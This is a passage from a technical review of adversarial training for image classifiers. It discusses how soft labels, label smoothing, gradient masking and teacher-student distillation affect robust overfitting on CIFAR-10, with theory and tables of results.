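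The theory behind the two corrections is weaker than these results. One theorem is that some temperature brings the prediction at least as close to the true label distribution as the uncorrected prediction, and another is that some interpolation weight does the same. Both hold trivially, since T = 1 and λ = 1 leave the prediction unchanged. The proof for temperature also contains a more useful result, that a suitable temperature gives a target at least as accurate as the inherited hard label if the network classifies the attacked image correctly and the clean image has only one possible class. The proof for interpolation assumes that the inherited label is still the most probable class. If people see an attacked image of a cat as a dog, this assumption fails and interpolation moves the target in the wrong direction.

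The theorems also allow each image its own T and λ, but the method uses one pair for all images. To check whether this is reasonable, Dong and colleagues blended each CIFAR-10 image with an image from another class and took the blending proportions as the true label distribution. The best values for individual images were similar, with T mostly between 0.5 and 1.5 and λ mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. But blending affects images much more evenly than an attack does, and one pair is unlikely to suit both the attacked images that keep their class and the few that lose it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections improve the targets only on average over the training set.

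A more basic problem is that the validation images have inherited labels too. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the logistic model trained on attacked inputs gives an input at 0.5 a 62% probability of being positive, while the true probability is 73%. A temperature of 0.5 would correct this model exactly, at every position. Minimising the validation loss would instead give a temperature of 1, because 62% of the inputs at that position after the attack are labelled positive. The procedure therefore does not correct the mismatch between inherited and true labels.

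On CIFAR-10, the temperature chosen using the validation loss was above 1, which suggests that the first network was too confident about attacked images it had not trained on. Memorisation produces this kind of overconfidence, so the method corrects the first network's overfitting more clearly than it corrects label noise.

### Targets that depend on the perturbation

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, make the target depend on how far the attacker has moved the image. The weight on the hard label is

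$$\Big(1-\min\big(1,\|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

and the rest goes to the uniform distribution. The power ρ sets how fast the label fades. With ten classes and ρ = 1, an image halfway to the limit gets 55% on its label and 5% on each other class. At the limit every class gets 10%.

This target would be a poor estimate of the true label distribution for almost every attacked photograph. Stutz and colleagues use it to make the network unsure about attacked images so that it can refuse to classify them. A soft label may therefore be useful even when it is inaccurate.

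*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) changes the objective instead of correcting individual labels. The usual objective requires local invariance, which means that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the radius. The new objective requires the prediction at x′ to match the true label distribution at x′, which may differ from the one at x. In the Gaussian example, an attack moves an input from 1 to 0.5, and the true probability of "positive" falls from 88% to 73%. The usual objective penalises a classifier that outputs 73% there, although 73% is correct. Under the new objective that classifier has no error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

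This is the label-noise account's recommendation in its purest form, but for photographs the distribution at x′ remains unknown. Pang and colleagues get round this by measuring error with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. Writing P for the true label distribution and f for the prediction, for any attacked image

$$\Big|D\big(P(x'),f(x')\big)-D\big(P(x),f(x')\big)\Big|\;\le\;D\big(P(x),P(x')\big)$$

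The difference between the usual error and the corrected one is therefore at most the amount by which the attack shifts the true label distribution. The experiments with people suggest that this shift is tiny for most photographs, and if so, the new definition barely changes the error on them. The choice of distance can still affect training, so a gain from this method would not by itself show that the shift is large.

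### Label distributions from people

People's judgements would be the most direct estimate of the right target. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained some classifiers on the full spread of human answers and others on the majority answer alone. For images they used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human judgements for each of 10,000 pictures. They chose 1,103 pictures to include many that people disagree about, and trained a small classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained network.

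Accuracy was practically the same, at 78.1% with the distributions and 78.5% with the majority label. The distributions brought the predictions closer to people's answers, cutting the average KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, from 0.596 to 0.406. The classifier's uncertainty also followed human disagreement more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.35 to 0.49. Predictions also moved closer to people's answers on two text datasets, and accuracy rose by 3.5 points on one of them. Validation loss began to rise later in training than with majority labels.

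Singh and colleagues did not attack any of these classifiers. They use improved robustness to mean that the classifier can train for longer before it overfits. Their labels also describe unaltered photographs, so testing the classifiers under attack would have shown only whether ambiguity in the original photographs matters, whereas the label-noise account concerns ambiguity that the attack adds.

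### When soft targets only weaken the attack

Soft targets can raise measured robustness by making attacks fail without making the network harder to fool. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that smoothing improved accuracy under several common attacks without adversarial training. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, then showed that such results can be misleading. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images with the smoothing parameter r set to 0.9, which leaves 19% of the target probability on the correct class and 9% on each of the others.

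| Attack at 8/255 | Adversarial training | Smoothing only |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.32% | 64.01% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.24% | 74.83% |
| PGD with an adaptive step size | 49.35% | 6.86% |
| PGD from deliberately varied starting points | 49.13% | 0.15% |

Smoothing appears far better than adversarial training under 20-step PGD, but an attack with well-chosen starting points reduces the smoothed model's accuracy to almost zero. The first two rows are already a warning sign, because accuracy rose by ten points when more steps should have made the attack stronger.

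Fu and colleagues trace the effect to the logits. Training on hard labels keeps widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. With smoothed labels, the loss rises once the gap passes an optimum, which is only about 0.75 for ten classes and a smoothing factor of r = 0.9. All the logits then lie close together, and the gradient often leads the attack away from the nearest point where the model's answer changes. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and restarting the attack from varied points avoids it.

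Masking can also occur within adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes a deliberately flawed method that combines label smoothing with a one-step training attack and a large random starting shift. The resulting network appears robust only because attacks on it fail. Lee and colleagues saw signs of masking on SVHN, where smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty raised accuracy under PGD by almost 24 points but accuracy under the stronger attack by only 7.

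Gradient masking does not explain the main CIFAR-10 results, which come from strong attacks. Dong and colleagues also used two attacks that need no gradients. Under one, Square Attack, robust accuracy fell from 53.5% to 48.9% late in training with hard labels but stayed at 55.2% with the rectified target. Lee and colleagues' gain on CIFAR-10 also remained under a gradient-free attack, though it shrank from 2.2 points to 1.0.

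### Whether the target has to be accurate

Soft targets reduce robust overfitting. They might do so because they describe attacked images more accurately, as the label-noise account holds, or because they keep the network from fitting hard images closely, whatever those images show. Li and Li's theory and the results with shuffled labels on hard images are both reasons to take the second explanation seriously. Soft targets should help under either explanation, so the useful comparisons vary the accuracy of the target and the closeness of the fit separately.

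On CIFAR-10, difficulty-proportional smoothing outperforms uniform smoothing by two points with the same average amount of softening, so the distribution of softening across images matters. This result does not separate the two explanations, because the hard images are both the most likely to have become ambiguous and the ones the network has to memorise.

Lee and colleagues ran a more informative comparison in which they kept the hard labels and gave difficult images less weight in the loss. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.20%, compared with 54.03% for softened labels. With TRADES it rose from 54.08% to 54.88%, compared with 55.19%. Reweighting alone therefore achieved between 60% and 75% of the gain from softening. Softening preserved clean accuracy better, by about one percentage point with PGD training and 0.7 points with TRADES. The reweighting result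 shows that correcting the labels is mostly unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the labels were right, because giving noisy examples less weight would also reduce the harm from wrong labels.

They also varied c_min, the weight on the hardest image's label. At c_min = 0.1, the hardest image's target gives all ten classes equal weight, so it contains no information about the image, and the targets of other very hard images contain little. Robust accuracy was still 53.92%, about two points above hard labels and within half a point of the best setting. With TRADES, this setting gave the highest robust accuracy of all, 55.38%. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points with PGD training and 1.6 with TRADES. Robustness, unlike clean accuracy, therefore seems to depend little on how accurate the hardest images' targets are.

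Dong and colleagues have evidence for the opposite view. When they tried a range of temperatures and interpolation weights on CIFAR-10, the values that best prevented overfitting also gave the lowest validation loss, which suggests that a more accurate target works better. But the tuned target also puts less weight on the hard label than the fixed one does, so it may work better because it is softer. For the attacked cat with logits of 2, 1.5 and −1, the fixed settings give 75% cat and the tuned ones 63%.

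A cleaner experiment would leave the weight on each image's own label unchanged and move the remaining weight to wrong classes chosen at random. This would keep the amount of softening the same for each image and remove only the information about which other classes it resembles. If that information matters, robust accuracy should fall. A fall would not prove label noise, though, because Wei and colleagues would also expect weight on similar classes to help, even when the image is unambiguous.

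Finding out whether soft labels help by correcting label noise or by limiting memorisation requires people to judge the attacked training images. Researchers could choose two groups of images that the network finds equally hard, one where people are still certain of the original class and one where they no longer are. They could then soften the labels of each group in a separate training run. If soft labels work by correcting label noise, they should help only in the second group, since the hard labels in the first are correct. If they work by limiting memorisation, they should help about equally in both.

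## Taking the target from a teacher model

A soft target can also come from a separate network that is already robust. In adversarial distillation, a student network, usually a smaller one, learns to reproduce this teacher network's predictions on attacked images. A more robust teacher often produces a less robust student, even though it should supply better targets if robust networks predict well on attacked images. Their predictions should then be closer to the true label distribution than inherited labels are.

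### The distillation loss

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced the method. For a student S, a teacher T, an image x with label y, and its attacked version x′, the loss is

$$\alpha\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_t(x'),\,T_t(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S_t(x),\,y\big)$$

Here KL is the KL divergence between the two predictions, and t is a temperature applied to both networks. In most runs they set α to 1, so they used the label y only to guide the attack. They used t = 30 on CIFAR-10, which makes the teacher's prediction look almost uniform. But the loss flattens the student's prediction in the same way, so a student that matched the teacher perfectly would be as confident as the teacher.

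A small network, MobileNet-V2, reached 46.9% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ordinary adversarial training. With a large teacher whose own robust accuracy was 56.6%, it reached 50.4%. A ResNet-18 teacher with only 44.5% robust accuracy was almost as effective, at 50.2%. The student still reached 44.6% when its teacher was a ResNet-18 with standard training and no robust accuracy. Much of the student's robustness therefore comes from training on attacked images, regardless of the teacher.

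Chen and colleagues (2021) used distillation to counter robust overfitting, taking the targets from a network early in its training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes a controlled version of this idea. Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung took two teachers from a single run of PGD training on a ResNet-18, one from the most robust checkpoint and one from the end. They trained new ResNet-18 students on each teacher's predictions. The earlier teacher reduced the students' overfitting, and the later one made it worse.

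### More robust teachers, less robust students

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compared 15 publicly available teachers on CIFAR-10, using six distillation methods and a ResNet-18 student. The table shows seven of the teachers, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In the names of the wide residual networks (WRN), the first number is the depth and the second the width.

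| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy, mean of six methods | Share of transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 43.17% | 20% |
| WRN-70-16 (a) | 70.69% | 46.40% | 37% |
| WRN-70-16 (b) | 64.20% | 50.20% | 68% |
| WRN-28-10 (a) | 63.38% | 42.05% | 15% |
| WRN-28-10 (b) | 59.53% | 48.50% | 65% |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 45.37% | 37% |

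The student reached 46.46% robust accuracy when trained with TRADES and no teacher. It scored three percentage points lower with the most robust teacher, the network from Bartoldson and colleagues. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between teacher and student robustness, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.3.

The difference in size between teacher and student, which earlier work gave as the cause, does not fully explain these results. The two WRN-28-10 teachers have the same design, but their students differ by more than six points. The ResNet-18 teacher is no larger than its student, and that student still did worse than one trained with TRADES.

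The last column of the table, the share of transferable images, is a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.94 across the 15 teachers. An image is transferable if an attack designed to fool the student moves the teacher's prediction at least as close to its prediction under a direct attack as to its prediction on the unaltered image. When few images are transferable, the teacher stays confident on images that fool the student. However, measuring this share requires attacking a student that the teacher has already trained, so it is more useful for describing a failure than for forecasting one.

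Lee and Chung tested whether confidence itself does harm by mixing growing amounts of the original hard label into the predictions of teacher WRN-70-16 (b), whose student hardly overfitted. They measured adversarial variance, which is how much predictions under attack differ between students trained on different halves of the data. It rose steadily with the share of the hard label, and students with higher variance overfitted more. Dong and colleagues also attribute robust overfitting to variance, but they trace the variance to wrong labels. In Lee and Chung's experiment, it grew as the target moved towards a label that most people would still accept. The result does not exclude label noise, because mixing in the hard label also brought back any inherited labels that the attack had made wrong.

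### A feature the student cannot represent

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* gives a theory of how a confident and correct teacher can harm a student. It builds on Li and Li's model of signal and noise patches, with two classes, y = ±1. In most training examples the signal patch is αyu, where u is a learnable feature and α is its strength. In a few it is αyv, where v is a feature orthogonal to u. The student's weights must stay orthogonal to v throughout training, so the student cannot detect v.

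Both teachers are robust and confident on examples with u. The confident teacher also uses v and gives the correct class a probability of nearly 100% on the unlearnable examples. The uncertain teacher ignores v and gives each class 50% on those examples.

Let q be the probability that the teacher gives the correct class, and p the probability that the student gives it on the attacked example. The gradient of the loss pushes the student's output towards the correct class with a strength of

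$$q-p$$

The student learns u early, because most examples share it. After that, the push depends on the kind of example and the teacher.

| Training example | Teacher's q | Student's p | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable, either teacher | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 |
| Unlearnable, confident teacher | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Unlearnable, uncertain teacher | 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0 |

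With the confident teacher, the student still has to raise p on the unlearnable examples, but it can't see their signal. All it can use is the random noise in their other patches, so it memorises that noise. This takes much longer than learning u. Up to constants and logarithms, the ratio of the two times is

$$\frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}}\approx N\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma\sqrt d}\right)^3$$

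where N is the number of training examples, d the number of values in a patch and σ√d the typical length of a noise patch. The factor N appears because each noise patch belongs to one example, while the signal is common to nearly all of them. Robust overfitting therefore starts late in this model, without any change in the learning rate.

Once the student has memorised a noise patch, an attacker can add an amplified copy of it to a new input and outweigh the signal from u. By the theorem, the student's robust error on new learnable inputs is then at least about one half. With the uncertain teacher, the student's response to noise stays as small as it was before training, and its robust error is close to zero. This guarantee holds for a limited training time, which is still longer than a student of the confident teacher needs to memorise the noise. Training on hard labels gives the same result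 as training with the confident teacher, because the two targets are almost identical.

### What the theorem assumes

The training attack may only weaken or strengthen the signal patch, whereas the test-time attack may change every patch. Lee and Chung argue that the student's failure under this restricted training attack shows that the teacher's supervision is at fault. But the restriction also lets the student memorise. The theorem requires the attack radius to exceed the largest value in any noise patch, so an unrestricted training attack could erase the patch that the student would otherwise memorise. Real networks fit unlearnable images even under unrestricted attacks, so they must use something this model leaves out.

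The theorem also requires d to be larger than the square of N. For CIFAR-10, N² is 2.5 billion, while an image has 3,072 values. The accompanying simulation also falls far short of this requirement, with 200 examples and patches of 100 values, but it shows the predicted pattern. As the share of unlearnable examples grew, the students trained on hard labels or by the confident teacher reached 100% robust training accuracy, but their robust test accuracy fell sharply. The uncertain teacher's student stayed robust. The attack removed at most a tenth of the signal, so the labels remained correct, unlike in Li and Li's simulation, where the attack could erase the signal.

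The student's inability to detect v represents a limit of its architecture, which does not explain the two cases in which teacher and student were both ResNet-18s. A teacher can also be confident because it trained on more data or memorised the images. The mechanism should still work in those cases, because the push on the student depends only on how confident the teacher is.

### An accurate target that does harm

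In this model, the target that matches the true label distribution is the harmful one. An unlearnable example contains αyv, which determines its class with certainty, and the attack is too weak to remove that term. The confident teacher's target is therefore correct and has no label noise in the sense of Dong and colleagues. The uncertain teacher's target is a total variation distance of 0.5 from the true label distribution, yet the student trained on it is robust.

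The label-noise account can explain this result if the target should describe the class probabilities given only what the student can represent. To a student that cannot detect v, an unlearnable example is only noise, so each class has a probability of 50% and the uncertain teacher's target is exactly right. The best target would then depend on the student as well as on the image, and even perfect human judgements of every attacked photograph could be too confident for a small network.

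If so, a confident teacher should harm smaller students more, because more images are unlearnable for them. The evidence is mixed. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, MobileNet-V2 fell further below its TRADES result than ResNet-18 did under all six distillation methods that Lee and Chung compared. With teacher WRN-28-10 (a), this happened under only one of the six.

It is also unclear how closely the photographs match the model. If an attack has made a photograph ambiguous, the teacher may be right to be uncertain about it, and its targets would then be better under either version of the account.

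### Entropy as a guide to choosing a teacher

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proposes choosing the teacher with the highest average entropy on the unlearnable images. Finding these images properly requires training 60 networks, so in practice the method uses the images that one adversarially trained network misclassifies at its most robust checkpoint. The method then attacks these images using that network and records the teacher's predictions on the attacked images.

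Across 19 public teachers, this entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors of it. The next table compares two teachers, with results averaged over five distillation methods.

| | Confident teacher (WRN-70-16) | Uncertain teacher (WRN-34-20) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on unlearnable images | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| Teacher's robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 66.10% | 57.71% |
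| Student's clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | 42.46% | 54.97% |
| Fall in robust accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

An entropy of 0.06 corresponds to about 99% probability on one class, and 1.88 to about 45% on one class with the rest spread evenly. The uncertain teacher nearly eliminated robust overfitting without lowering clean accuracy. But the reduction in overfitting accounts for only part of its advantage. The students' accuracy under PGD differs by 12.5 points at the end of training, and if the fall in robust accuracy was measured with the same attack, the gap was already nearly six points at the peak. The theory is about late training, so it doesn't explain this earlier difference.

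A teacher that is uncertain about the unlearnable images is probably less confident in general, so the high correlation does not show that those images are what matters. Lee and Chung do not compare their measure with the teacher's entropy on the whole training set. Better evidence comes from the training sets in which they replaced learnable images with unlearnable ones. With a confident teacher, overfitting grew, as it had with hard labels, but with an uncertain teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable. The uncertain teacher's student never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, which suggests that it did not fit some of the unlearnable images.

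The attack radius provides a further check. The table shows the student's robust accuracy with four of the teachers from the earlier comparison.

| Teacher (entropy) | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (1.91) | 80.18% | 72.03% | 55.47% | 48.11% |
| WRN-70-16 (b) (1.58) | 81.42% | 71.13% | 53.48% | 44.46% |
| WRN-94-16 (0.87) | 79.89% | 66.70% | 44.39% | 37.27% |
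| WRN-28-10 (a) (0.20) | 79.46% | 65.47% | 41.85% | 35.31% |

At radii of 4/255 and above, the students rank in the order of their teachers' entropy. At 2/255, the students of the two most uncertain teachers swap places, and all the students are within two points of each other. The theory predicts that the choice of teacher should matter little at this radius, because hardly any images are unlearnable. The label-noise account predicts the same, because such a small attack should make very few labels wrong.

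A confident teacher can still be useful if its most confident predictions get less weight in training. Lee and Chung weight each training image by the teacher's entropy on the attacked version. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, the ResNet-18 student reached 50.3% robust accuracy, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier distillation method. With an already uncertain teacher, the gain was only 0.1 points. Their method also averages the student's parameters over the later epochs, which reduces robust overfitting by itself, so the weighting may not account for all of the gain.

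Both this method and that of Lee and colleagues reduce the pressure to fit hard images with high confidence, so their results need not conflict. Lee and colleagues improved robustness by giving hard images less weight, while here images on which the teacher is uncertain, which are often hard, get more. Lee and colleagues used one-hot labels, so a lower weight reduced the pressure to fit a hard image with full confidence. When the teacher is uncertain, the target itself has low confidence, so giving the image more weight does not add that pressure.

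### Sharper labels for harder classes

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, recommend something close to the opposite for whole classes. Adversarially trained networks are much less robust on some classes than on others, and Zhao and colleagues want to narrow the gap. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they first took 20% of the weight off every label, then took 5% off the labels of hard classes and 35% off those of easy ones. With this change, robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average over all classes barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

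Their distillation method makes this adjustment automatically by giving each class its own temperature for the teacher's predictions. It lowers the temperature, which sharpens the targets, for classes on which the student makes more errors. They also give a theorem that, with two classes, sharper labels for the hard class and softer labels for the easy class narrow the difference in error, as long as the hard class remains harder. The difference can narrow without the average error falling, because the easy class may get worse.

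If hard classes are the ones that attacks make most ambiguous, the label-noise account implies that they should get softer labels, and these results count against it. The entropy rule is easier to reconcile with the results, because it applies to individual images, and a hard class also contains many images that the student can learn. Sharper labels for cats and softer ones for similar classes probably make the network more likely to predict "cat" when an image is ambiguous, which improves results for cats and worsens them for those similar classes. That would explain why the average hardly changes. Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness, so the comparison does not show how sharper labels affect overfitting late in training.

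### Adapting the teacher to the student

If the best target depends on what the student can represent, it may help to adjust the teacher to its student. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first distils a student in the usual way, then freezes it and trains the teacher to agree with the student's predictions. It then uses the adjusted teacher to train the same student for another 30 epochs.

The gains are small. With a WRN-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.65% to 53.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.17% to 29.00% on CIFAR-100, starting from the stronger of two distillation methods. The extra epochs could account for part of the increase. The adjustment also does not consistently make the teacher less certain. For unaltered images, the teacher learns to match the student's prediction on a version altered to make the correct answer easier, which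 tends to raise the teacher's confidence. Li, Liu and colleagues do not report the teacher's entropy before and after the adjustment, so their result is only weak support for fitting the target to the student.
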